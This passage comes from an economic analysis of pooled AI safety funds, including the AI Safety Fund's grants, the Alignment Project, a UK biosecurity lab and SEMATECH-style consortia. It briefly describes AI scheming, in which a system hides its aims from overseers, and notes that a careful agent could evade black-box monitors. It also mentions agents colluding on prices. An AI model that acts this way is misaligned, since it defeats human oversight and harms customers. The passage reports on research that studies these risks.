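The announcement came on 11 December, 325 days after the first deadline and 314 days after the second. That gap is almost as long as the longest project the calls allowed. The Forum wrote that the researchers "have received" their money but did not say when, so they may have been paid earlier, and some could have been well into their projects by the time of the announcement. People outside the process first saw this list, which covers about half of the pool, more than two years after the launch.

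### What the second round bought

The table groups the 11 projects by what their titles suggest.

| Subject | Grantee | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | California Institute of Technology | Detection of "protein mimetic" biological threats |
| Biology | Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks |
| Biology | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | People's performance in security work with and without AI |
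| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | Benchmark and uplift study on industrial control systems |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cyber risks of agents that can operate a computer |
| Agents | Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming |
| Agents | SecureBio | Tests of agents on tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| Agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents |
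| Agents | University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in regulating groups of agents |
| Language models generally | FAR.AI | Measurement of the "safety-adversary gap" |

Six of these are clearly about biology or cybersecurity, or seven counting SecureBio's project, so the round probably funded fewer than the eight to ten projects Meridian had planned on those subjects. Meridian may have received too few good proposals or had less money than expected. None of the titles mentions watermarks or synthetic media, although the third call covered them.

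Most of the projects measure danger or study how models behave. Only three, on threat detection, scheming monitors and agent oversight, seem mainly intended to produce safeguards. None of the projects obviously changes how developers train models, even though the biosecurity call had invited work on removing dangerous knowledge from them. The emphasis on measurement fits the purpose the Forum announced in 2023, but it means the fund has paid for little research like the honesty-training example, where the spillovers to rival developers are especially large.

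### Two biological benchmarks and a scheming monitor

The fund's best-documented results are two sets of biological test questions. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported that both were complete. The question sets almost certainly came from the first round, since applications for the second had closed only that January.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether an AI model can give practical help with virus research. Many of its 322 questions require the model to interpret original photographs and microscope pictures as well as text. The questions are about troubleshooting. A person following a published method can still get stuck when an experiment fails, and a model that can explain what went wrong from the evidence removes some of that difficulty. This help is useful both to a legitimate virologist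 and to someone trying to make a weapon, so experts checked the questions, because a score means little if the supposedly correct advice would not work in a laboratory.

SecureBio made the test available to developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. In economic terms, the test is a club good with unusually broad access, because users need a legitimate use for it but do not have to have paid for it. This avoids much of the loss from keeping results within a group of companies. Whether the test made AI systems safer depends on how developers used the scores, such as whether one of them strengthened its safeguards after a high score. The Forum's June post did not cover this.

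Nemesys Insights produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. It organised them by the sequence of steps an attacker would have to complete, so that a developer can see which step a model helps with most and put safeguards there first. In June 2025 the prompts, the software for using them and the related papers were still waiting for an information-hazard review, which checks whether publishing them could help an attacker. Meridian had promised in 2024 to make research outcomes public, but the fund had chosen subjects in which publishing everything is sometimes unwise.

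SecureBio and Nemesys also won grants in the second round, for different projects. Giving more money to teams that have delivered is sensible, but it means at least two of the 11 grants went to organisations the fund had already supported.

Apollo Research's second-round project deals with scheming, in which an AI system pursues an aim while hiding it from the people in charge. The title specifies "black box" monitors, which check what an agent receives, writes and does, but not the computation inside the model. A careful enough agent could therefore leave nothing suspicious for them to detect. But an outside group can build such monitors without privileged access to a company's model, which suits a fund that supports only research on deployed systems.

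The December announcement gives the project's title but no findings. Companies have strong commercial reasons to pay for monitors themselves, so the pool's grant adds most if Apollo publishes general methods that several developers can adapt, or finds failures that developers would not have looked for in their own monitors. It adds least if the companies were already doing the same work internally.

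The Forum's June post also described a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out a biological procedure. The Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio were funding the study, which the post presented separately from the benchmarks that the AI Safety Fund supported.

### From Meridian to the Forum

The fund lost its administrator while the second-round proposals were under review or awaiting announcement. On 12 May 2025, 16 weeks after the first deadline, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would close, citing a shrinking supply of projects and a bad funding climate for US nonprofits. It planned to lay off most of its staff and finish winding down by the end of September. The Forum, which dates the announcement to June, has managed the fund directly since then. Meridian's problems had no obvious connection to AI, but they probably explain some of the delay in announcing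 the grants.

The move from Meridian to the Frontier Model Forum changed who controls the money. Companies could already influence the fund through their experts on the advisory committee, but Meridian did not answer to a board of company representatives, as the Forum does. An earlier version of the Forum's page on the fund described it as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". The current page still describes the research as independent, but the fund is no longer administered independently.

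In a transition notice that survives in an unofficial copy of its website, the AI Safety Fund said the Forum's close connection to leading developers would help match research to new safety priorities. This argument has some merit, because developers know which abilities are appearing in unreleased models and which tests are no longer informative, while a general-purpose consultancy has to learn these things from others.

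The drawback is clearest for proposals that could embarrass a member company. Suppose a university team wants to test whether one member's released model falls short of the company's own safety policy. Before the change, the team would have applied to Meridian. Now it would apply to a body that the company helps to oversee, and it might reasonably choose a less awkward subject. This example is not evidence that the Forum has rejected or altered such a project. The pressure would be hard to observe, though, because there is no record of proposals that researchers decide not to write.

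It is also unclear who chose the 11 recipients. Meridian wrote the calls and collected the applications, and under the transition notice the Forum was to announce the outcome. The Forum described the selection as rigorous but did not say whether Meridian had made the decisions before the handover. If Meridian had, the second round was chosen under the old arrangement, and no grants have yet been announced that could be used to judge the new one.

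### The money that is left

The Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research. It has not said how much remains, either in the December announcement or in the plans described on the fund's page. The fund started with just over $10 million, and just over $5 million went to the second round, so the first round, running costs and the remainder together account for roughly $5 million. Impala, a database of nonprofits, lists Meridian Prime's revenue as $13.1 million and its operating budget as $1.9 million for the 2024 filing year. These figures would be consistent with the fund having received most of its money and spent little of it, but they cover all of Meridian Prime's work, so they don't show how much the fund itself had received or spent.

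There is no sign of new money in 2026. In August, the fund's page listed no news after the December 2025 announcement and still described a $10 million-plus initiative with two rounds of grants. Meserole gave the same figure when he testified in June. In 2023 the companies had called that amount "initial funding", which suggested that more might follow.

Tax returns for Meridian Prime and the Forum could fill some of the gaps. The US form that OpenAI's nonprofit filed requires an organisation to list each domestic recipient of more than $5,000, so the equivalent returns for these two could identify individual grants. Returns can take a long time to appear, and OpenAI signed its return for 2024 in November 2025.

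### Would the research have happened anyway?

More than 100 teams applied to the second round, but this is weak evidence that the fund supported research that would otherwise have gone unfunded, because the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find another funder. The selection criteria increased the risk of funding work that others would have supported by giving weight to a team's track record, although Meridian was willing to consider newcomers with a well-designed project and suitable advisers. In all three calls, Meridian also offered to pass strong applications to other philanthropists, with the applicants' permission, so it evidently thought that others might pay for some of this research. If those referrals led to grants, the fund may have brought about more research than it paid for, but it may equally have supported projects that another donor would have funded.

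The rejected proposals could help show whether the fund supported work that would not otherwise have happened. The fund turned down about 90 or more, and reviewers had criteria for ranking them. A researcher with access to those rankings could compare the projects just above and just below the funding cutoff, and check how many of those below it went ahead with other money. If most did, the fund added little beyond convenience. If most were abandoned, much of the $5 million probably went to work that would not otherwise have existed. This would be better evidence than a count of applications, but with only 11 grants the comparison would be rough, and it would not show whether the donors had cut their own safety spending to make their contributions.

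## The record of other joint arrangements between AI companies

Since 2025, AI companies have promised far more to joint projects led by governments and philanthropies than they paid into the AI Safety Fund. Most of these pledges are computing credits and access to the companies' models, which are hard to compare with cash.

### A call for research on interacting agents

AI agents that are safe individually can still cause harm together. Suppose five retailers each use an agent to set prices, and each agent learns to match the others' increases. Customers pay more, although nobody told the agents to collude. A developer testing one agent alone would have found nothing wrong. A developer that finds a way to prevent this protects its rivals' customers as much as its own.

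In June 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent AI safety. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priorities: building realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces; studying how the abilities of a group of agents grow with its size; stress-testing the systems that agents use to prove their identity and make commitments; and developing ways to monitor large numbers of agents already in use.

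Two of the partners, Schmidt Sciences and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, are philanthropic. The Living Library describes the other two as a British nonprofit research group, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the British government's "moonshot" agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Google is the only AI developer involved, so the call does not pool money from rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI can use whatever the researchers publish without paying for it. Google may still expect to run enough agents to make the research worth paying for, like the large member in Olson's "privileged" groups. But the partners did not announce how they were dividing the $10 million, and Google's share could be small.

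Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or up to $1 million for a larger project, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at the upper limit or about 33 at the lower one. One selection criterion is whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. This is a direct attempt to select for additionality, which was not among the AI Safety Fund's published criteria. Applying it requires guessing what companies would otherwise do, though Google DeepMind knows more than most reviewers about its own current work.

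Schmidt Sciences manages the applications, but the funders do not pool their money. Each funder can consider every proposal and attach its own conditions to the projects it pays for. This probably makes funders easier to recruit, since none has to pay for work it dislikes. It also means that a good proposal can fail because no funder wants to be associated with it.

Schmidt Sciences normally leaves intellectual property with the researchers, so access to the results will depend on them and their institutions. Applications closed on 8 August. The partners planned to name the recipients in autumn 2026 but do not appear to have done so by early December.

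### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project comes closer to a fund that rival companies pay into. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. It funds research on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* named two company backers, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

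OpenAI, Microsoft and several other funders joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, and its total funding rose to £27 million. The project has since awarded slightly more than that to over 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Canadian and Australian public bodies, ARIA, Schmidt Sciences and several other philanthropic and private funders also support it. Four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, all but Google and Meta, are backers. They include Amazon, which is not on the Forum's list of donors to the AI Safety Fund.

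The four companies' contributions are quite different. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promised a grant of $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total and seven and a half times its recorded 2024 payment to the AI Safety Fund. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Anthropic said it would contribute computing resources, in a post quoted in LatestLY's *Anthropic Joins UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project To Contribute Compute Resources* (2025). The government announced Microsoft's support without giving a figure.

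More than 800 teams from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, fewer than one in thirteen applicants. The institute announced the grants in February 2026, about 23 weeks after the September deadline. The AI Safety Fund took twice as long to announce its second round, which was much smaller.

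OpenAI's money probably paid for projects that the institute would otherwise have turned down. The average grant was about £450,000, so £5.6 million covers roughly 12 projects, and the institute was already choosing from a shortlist when the total grew. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said its contribution would increase the number of vetted teams receiving support without influencing which were chosen. The evidence that the money funded additional research is better than it is for the AI Safety Fund, but it is incomplete. Some of those teams might have found other funders, and OpenAI might otherwise have given the money to different researchers, as its nonprofit did with its university grants in 2024.

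The funders have more say over the grants than OpenAI's reported statement suggests. Shortlisted teams spend four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor", and a panel that excludes the sponsors then assesses the proposals. But *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allows each funder to score the applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. A company could use this right to favour work that helps its products, or to avoid work that embarrasses it. There is no evidence that any company has done so, and OpenAI may have chosen not to use the right.

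Some of the project's advisers also have ties to the companies or to an applicant. They include Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Another adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. The advisers guide the project's overall direction, and the institute does not say that they choose the grantees. In a field this small, a board with no such ties would probably have much less expertise.

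The grants support more basic research than the AI Safety Fund's do. LawZero is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language that people can inspect. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems. A Stanford group is testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what sort of model training will produce. This research is far from any product and would be useful to every developer if it worked, so the economic case for pooling is stronger for it than for most tests of existing models.

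The institute usually pays recipients monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. This lets it stop paying for a stalled project, but a small nonprofit has to find other money to begin the work.

In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February, the UK government promised a second round of the programme for the summer. According to the project's website, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

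### The British biosecurity laboratory

In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with headline backing of up to £300 million. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits (prepaid use of its AI models), along with "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, stresses that none of the companies' share is cash.

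The laboratory will begin by using AI to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Most of this work protects people from natural outbreaks and from the misuse of AI models. It does not make the models themselves less dangerous, so it is not AI safety research in the usual sense. The benefits would go mainly to the public, so companies pooling only their own money would be unlikely to pay for it.

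The laboratory will be an independent nonprofit, and the government hopes that philanthropists will contribute too. A scientific advisory committee, whose members the government has yet to name, will support it. Google DeepMind plans to collaborate on research and may also provide model access. Stan found no director, site or start date in the announcement, and no period over which the government would spend its £100 million. The Cabinet Office gave no rules on who may use the results. British health and defence agencies will work closely with the laboratory, so it will probably restrict some of its findings.

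### Contributions in kind

Companies now commonly make *in-kind contributions*, giving computing credits, model access or staff time in place of cash. In October 2026, the chip maker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British AI safety research, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 per grant in credits for its own model-training service, to study the safety of models whose weights anyone can download.

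Credits can cost the giver much less than their stated value. Suppose a company gives a laboratory £100 million of model credits at list price, and running the models costs 30% of that price. The gift costs the company £30 million if the laboratory uses all the credits and £15 million if it uses half. The company has already paid to develop the models, and that cost does not rise when another laboratory uses them.

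This holds only while the company has spare computing capacity. If paying customers would have used the same machines, the company gives up the full £100 million in sales. Frontier developers have often been short of computing power, so the cost could be anywhere in this range and could change from month to month. Staff time is also expensive if it takes experienced engineers away from other work. But the company may gain from researchers learning to use its products and finding faults in them.

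For researchers, credits can pay for experiments that a university could never afford. Access can be even more valuable because some of it is not for sale. A public model may refuse to answer detailed questions about a dangerous virus, even from someone designing a vaccine. Trusted access usually lets approved researchers use model abilities that the company withholds from everyone else.

Researchers should prefer cash to ordinary credits, though, because cash can pay for credits and also for things credits can't cover, such as a virologist's salary or laboratory equipment. Credits also tie the work to the company that issued them. A team with £1 million of credits from one developer can't spend them on testing a rival's model, even if the rival's is more dangerous. This restriction makes companies more willing to give, since the research is more likely to concern their own systems, but it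 also makes the gift less like a contribution to a common pool.

A company can also take back access more easily than cash. It can retire a model, tighten its terms of use or decline to renew the credits, and a research programme built around that model must then end or start over. Other researchers may be unable to repeat the original experiments. The Cabinet Office did not announce how long the two companies' commitments last or when they may end them. A contract could solve much of this problem by guaranteeing access for a set period, whatever the research finds. Without one, the laboratory might hesitate to publish findings that one of its suppliers dislikes.

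### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a different kind of joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published in late September 2026, reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027. They had considered several well-known people for chief executive, and the name was still tentative. As of early December, there was no sign that they had launched it.

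The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to Stan, this plan stalled when a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The companies then went ahead without the government.

A voluntary AI body would lack much of what makes the FINRA model work. FINRA is a private organisation, but US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it. A government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion can put the firm out of business. A voluntary AI body could expel a developer that released a model without the agreed tests, but the developer could keep selling the model. Expulsion would have force only if customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership. A body with real power over competitors would also raise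 antitrust questions.

The authority's reported functions do not include funding research. But if it required every member to test for dangerous biological knowledge, members might pay jointly to develop good tests. Compulsory membership fees could also fund research, though a developer could avoid them by not joining, unless membership became necessary for doing business.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Cash or kind | Who picks the projects | Who may use the results |
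|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent research call | Google DeepMind, Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation; shares not announced | Grants | The funders, in a process that Schmidt Sciences manages | Normally up to the researchers, who keep the intellectual property |
| Alignment Project | Governments, philanthropies, investors, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS | Both | The UK AI Security Institute, with a review panel; funders may also score applications | No general rule announced; applicants explain how they will share findings |
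| AI Biosecurity Lab | British government, OpenAI and Anthropic | Government money; credits, access and support from the companies | Not announced | Not announced; British public agencies are intended users |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | Not announced | No research grants reported | Does not apply |

### The pools beside other spending

The AI Safety Fund, the multi-agent call and the Alignment Project together come to about $56 million, if the multi-agent funders spend their full $10 million. This includes about $36 million for the Alignment Project, converted from £27 million at the rate implied by OpenAI's grant. The total covers commitments made over roughly three years and includes substantial public and philanthropic money. The companies' own cash contributions must be considerably smaller, but too few are public to add up. The total excludes the biosecurity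 laboratory because most of its backing is in kind and most of its initial work is on defences against disease.

Companies' research budgets are far larger. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year. At that rate, OpenAI would spend $56 million in about a day and a half. The $6.7 billion figure comes from press reports of a private company's accounts, and it covers all research, including the very expensive computing used to develop new models. Microsoft's audited accounts are more reliable, but they are less relevant because the research and development spending they show, about $32 billion in the year to June 2025, covers everything from office software to games.

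No good public figure exists for how much any of these companies spends on safety. Calculating one would be hard even with full access to the accounts, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. At the rate OpenAI spent on research in the first half of 2025, 1% of its research budget for the year would be about $134 million, more than twice the three pools combined. The true share spent on safety could be well above or below 1%. Even so, the pools are probably a small addition to the companies' own safety research. They matter more to outside researchers, for whom a $450,000 grant can pay for a whole project.

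The pools are also too small to be a good test of free riding. None of these arrangements shows whether rivals would keep paying if each company's contribution were $100 million a year in cash.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, more than eight times as much as the three pools combined. This pays for the institute's staff and testing as well as grants, and the article does not give the period the funding covers. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive only about $10 million in 2026, roughly the size of the AI Safety Fund.

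A single philanthropic grant can also be as large as a pooled fund. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might resist oversight, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. That is about as much as the entire Alignment Project. One grant is a poor guide to annual philanthropic spending on AI safety, but it shows that the companies' pools are not the only large source of money for outside researchers.

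Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares as planned. If 0.1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $40 million a year, more than the Alignment Project awarded in its only round. But the donors would owe their fortunes to the companies being studied, and a fall in those companies' share prices would reduce the money available for studying them.

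## Statistical studies of research consortia in semiconductors and other industries

American chip companies set up two bodies for joint research in the 1980s. The Semiconductor Research Corporation pools company money to pay for university research, so it is the more similar of the two to the AI Safety Fund. SEMATECH was a laboratory in Austin, Texas, where engineers from competing companies worked together and the government paid about half the cost. The main statistical studies cover SEMATECH and other joint research ventures, so they are better evidence about consortia than about grant funds.

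### How SEMATECH worked

Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH in 1987, as Japanese producers took a growing share of the world chip market. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) puts its budget at about $200 million a year, of which the Defense Department contributed just under half. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large companies. One with $3 billion in sales paid 0.5%, while one with $50 million would have paid 2%. Some smaller companies said they could not afford to join.

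Member companies also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each. SEMATECH worked on manufacturing methods, such as etching finer lines onto silicon, and did not design or sell chips. Members could still do as much of their own research as they liked.

At first, an equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH dropped the ban in late 1991, although members could still get new machines six to nine months before non-members.

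Around the same time, SEMATECH moved from doing research in its own laboratory to paying equipment makers to develop better machines. These projects took about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. The change made SEMATECH more like a grant fund and spread the benefits more widely, because anyone could eventually buy the machines. LSI Logic, Micron Technology and Harris left in 1992 and 1993. The theory of free riding predicts that members will leave as results become more open, but all three complained about the change of subject. They had joined to develop processes for making advanced chips and did not want to give cash to suppliers.

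### Members spent less on research

Irwin and Klenow studied whether SEMATECH membership changed how much research a company did, using the accounts of 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993. The data included only six of SEMATECH's 14 members, because chips were not the main business of companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard.

| Average research spending as a share of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
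|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Newer companies that did a lot of research could explain why members appeared to fall behind in the raw averages, so Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each company's usual level of research, its spending in the previous year, its age, and changes that affected the whole industry in a given year. After these adjustments, membership was associated with a fall of between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points in research as a share of sales. Their rough central figure of 1.4 points came to about $300 million a year for the members in the sample, or 9% of the sample's total research. The spending figures included SEMATECH dues, so the fall was not simply money that members had moved from their own research to the consortium.

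Irwin and Klenow considered two hypotheses about SEMATECH's purpose. The "commitment" hypothesis is that it made members pay for research whose results leak to rivals, which should have raised their research spending. The "sharing" hypothesis is that it let members stop repeating one another's work, so they should have spent less and still learned as much. The fall in spending fits the sharing hypothesis better.

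Their model can also be used to estimate how useful the joint research would have to be. Suppose 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government matches them, so that SEMATECH's budget equals 28% of one member's sales. If a dollar of SEMATECH research can replace θ dollars of a member's own, each member can cut its own research by 28θ% of sales. After the 1% it pays in dues, its total spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales. A fall of 1.4% of sales implies that θ is about 0.09, meaning that each dollar SEMATECH spent needed to replace only about nine cents of each member's own research.

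Nine cents for each of 14 members adds up to about $1.20, so by this arithmetic joint research was only slightly cheaper than separate research. Most of the members' net saving came from the government, which paid half the budget. Without that money, the saving would have been about 0.2% of sales instead of 1.4%.

Spending may instead have fallen because the members stopped trying to outdo one another, as the model of joint research choice predicts when few findings leak. Unlike a cut in duplicated research, this drop in effort would leave the companies knowing less.

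Members' results could in principle distinguish the two explanations for the research saving. Irwin and Klenow's estimates of members' growth in output per worker ranged from slightly slower than non-members' to almost six percentage points a year faster. The margins of error were so wide that Irwin and Klenow called the exercise uninformative. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7% of sales relative to non-members', but easing off on research would have raised profits too. The rise was also several times larger than the research saving, so most of it probably had some other cause.

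SEMATECH members never agreed to limit their own research, which is some evidence that they did not reduce their effort. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 past and present members what had happened to their budgets. Of the five that replied, three said that their total research spending had not changed and two said that greater efficiency had let them spend less. However, a company that had simply reduced its effort would be unlikely to say so.

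### How well the estimate held up

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. Two sets of columns in the main table had been swapped. One estimate also had a misplaced decimal point and was printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points when it should have been 0.01, which is effectively zero.

That estimate counted every company equally. When larger companies counted for more, the fall was 1.53 points, with a standard error of 0.52. (The standard error measures how far an estimate might be off by chance. Statisticians usually treat an estimate as different from zero if it is at least twice its standard error.) So the finding depends on giving most of the weight to big companies. This is defensible for measuring the industry's total research, but it means that a handful of firms determine the result.

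The comparison group had problems too. Flamm and Wang found that 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in producing chips. They added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, which should have made the estimates more precise, but the errors grew. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the estimated effect ranged from a rise of 1.2 points to a fall of 6.5 points, depending on which companies they included and how they weighted them. They concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that the basic method was missing something important.

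They also objected to the assumption that joint research replaces a company's own research, because it can make that research more worthwhile. Suppose two companies must each do $6 million of preliminary work before a $5 million project of their own, and each project would bring in $10 million. Alone, each company would lose $1 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $8 million and makes $2 million. Sharing raises total research spending from zero to $16 million, without any spillovers between the companies' own projects.

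AI safety research could easily work this way. A developer that gets a good test for dangerous biological knowledge from a pool has a stronger reason to pay for research on safeguards, because it can find out whether they work. A study like Irwin and Klenow's would then show members spending more. If six companies shared one test instead of building six versions of it, the study would show them spending less, which could also be good.

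Some duplication in safety research is useful, though. A second team that builds its own biological test can catch mistakes in the first team's test. Chip makers need this kind of check less because a faulty process shows up in faulty chips.

The small number of AI companies would also make a similar study difficult. Irwin and Klenow compared six Sematech members with 65 other companies, and their result was still shaky. The Frontier Model Forum has six members too, but far fewer than 65 other companies train similar models.

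### What members thought it was worth

Another approach is to ask the members. Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, calculated members' rate of return on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. Link and Finan (1997) wrote in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* that such studies were conspicuously rare, partly because consortium managers and member companies both thought an evaluation would lack rigour.

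Flamm and Wang point out that the companies had never systematically tracked what they gained from SEMATECH, so the study relied on what they believed the benefits to be. It counted a benefit as zero if a company was unwilling to guess its value, which probably made the estimated return too low. The calculation also covered only gains to members, and did not account for what others gained or whether members would have done the research anyway.

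These weaknesses are serious but manageable for chips, because an engineer can make a reasonable guess at the value of fewer defective wafers. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, against payments to SEMATECH of about $17 million a year. A safety team would find it much harder to put a dollar value on learning that its model can't help someone make a virus, because if nothing goes wrong, nobody can say what the test prevented. Under Link, Teece and Finan's rules, much of the value of safety research would be counted as zero.

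Share prices offer a way to estimate a consortium's benefits without asking companies. Flamm and Wang describe an unpublished 1996 thesis by John Horrigan on how the stock market reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Shares in members that both made chips and built them into their own products, such as IBM, gained a good deal. Shares in specialist chip makers such as Intel gained little, and there was some evidence that non-members' shares gained too. Investors can value cheaper chips, but they have little reason to value the prevention of harm that a company would never have had to pay for, so this method would also miss most of the value of safety research.

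The most convincing evidence that members valued SEMATECH is that they contributed more after federal funding ended, by mutual agreement, in fiscal 1996. Foreign companies later joined, and the organisation became International SEMATECH. Members who could have left chose to pay the full cost, which is better evidence than a survey answer. This shows that the research was worth buying, but not that members would have gone without it if the consortium had not existed.

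None of the AI funds has faced a comparable test. The AI Safety Fund's members would face one if the Forum asked them to contribute again without philanthropic co-funding.

### When the government withdrew first

Congress planned a successor to carry on SEMATECH's kind of work, but it did not get as far as SEMATECH. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a consortium of government and industry that would do research, train workers and invest in startups. A nonprofit called Natcast, created in 2023, was to run the center and manage up to $7.4 billion.

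Natcast planned three large facilities, in New York, California and Arizona, for work too large for a university laboratory and too early for a company's production line. Its founders hoped industry money would eventually sustain it. Their model was imec, a Belgian research centre that was fully government-funded when it began in 1984 but received 75% of its budget from industry by 2024, as Zhang (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*.

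In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cancelled the arrangement. Lutnick (2025) wrote to Natcast's chief executive that the previous administration had set up Natcast in violation of federal law, so its funding agreement was invalid. The Justice Department reasoned that only Congress can authorise a corporation to act as a government agency, though it had informally suggested to the Biden administration that the plan was lawful. The Department of Commerce announced in a press release on its *CHIPS and Science Act* page that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, would take over the centre immediately.

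By November 2025 Natcast had laid off most of its staff, and none of the three facilities was going ahead under the centre. NIST was inviting proposals of at least $10 million each and encouraging applicants to offer the government a financial return. Two former officials told Zhang they expected the money to go to product development at private companies instead of exploratory research. Another thought that many companies would not take part again after spending years on a plan that had disappeared.

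Other programmes under the same law have continued. In October 2026, Penn State University unveiled new chip research equipment with $4.3 million in funding and in-kind support from the Midwest Microelectronics Consortium (Oberdick, 2026, *Penn State unveils new semiconductor research capabilities*).

SEMATECH's members had been paying half its costs for years when public funding ended. Natcast still depended on the government, and its industry partners had no comparable stake in keeping it going. Two cases with such different politics can't establish a rule, but the risk is relevant to joint AI research that relies on public money, such as the British biosecurity laboratory. If a government can end its contribution at any time, it matters whether the companies have put in enough money to want to continue.

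### Japanese consortia and what made them work

Finding out which kinds of consortia work best requires comparing several. Japan's government sponsored a large number, and *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) uses the usable data on about 145 of them that began between 1980 and 1992.

Branstetter and Sakakibara measured the consortia's results by counting patents. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to patent categories, and the researchers counted each member's patents in those categories before, during and after the project. They did the same for similar companies that had not taken part. This comparison matters because governments tend to start consortia in fields that are already growing quickly, where everyone's patents would have risen anyway.

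They also counted American patents separately. A Japanese company had to translate and reformat its application before filing in the United States, so it probably filed there only for its better ideas.

Members' patents rose more than non-members'. The estimated effect was large in the simpler comparisons but only about 5% in the one that most carefully allowed for differences between companies. This gain was on top of what the research money alone would predict.

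Oddly, members' advantage levelled off or fell in the fourth to eighth years, when most consortia were ending, and then grew. In many of the projects, the consortium owned the patents from the joint research. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspected that companies were holding back discoveries until the project ended so that they could own them. Alternatively, companies may have needed a few more years of their own work to turn the joint research into something they could patent.

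To find out which consortia did best, they compared the same company's results across the different consortia it had joined. This is a good design because a company that is good at research should be good at it in all of them. Three characteristics are most relevant to AI companies.

Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technologies, with similarity measured by patent overlap. This result held in the strictest test, which also controlled for differences between the consortia. It fits the theory that joint research is most valuable where companies can readily use one another's findings.

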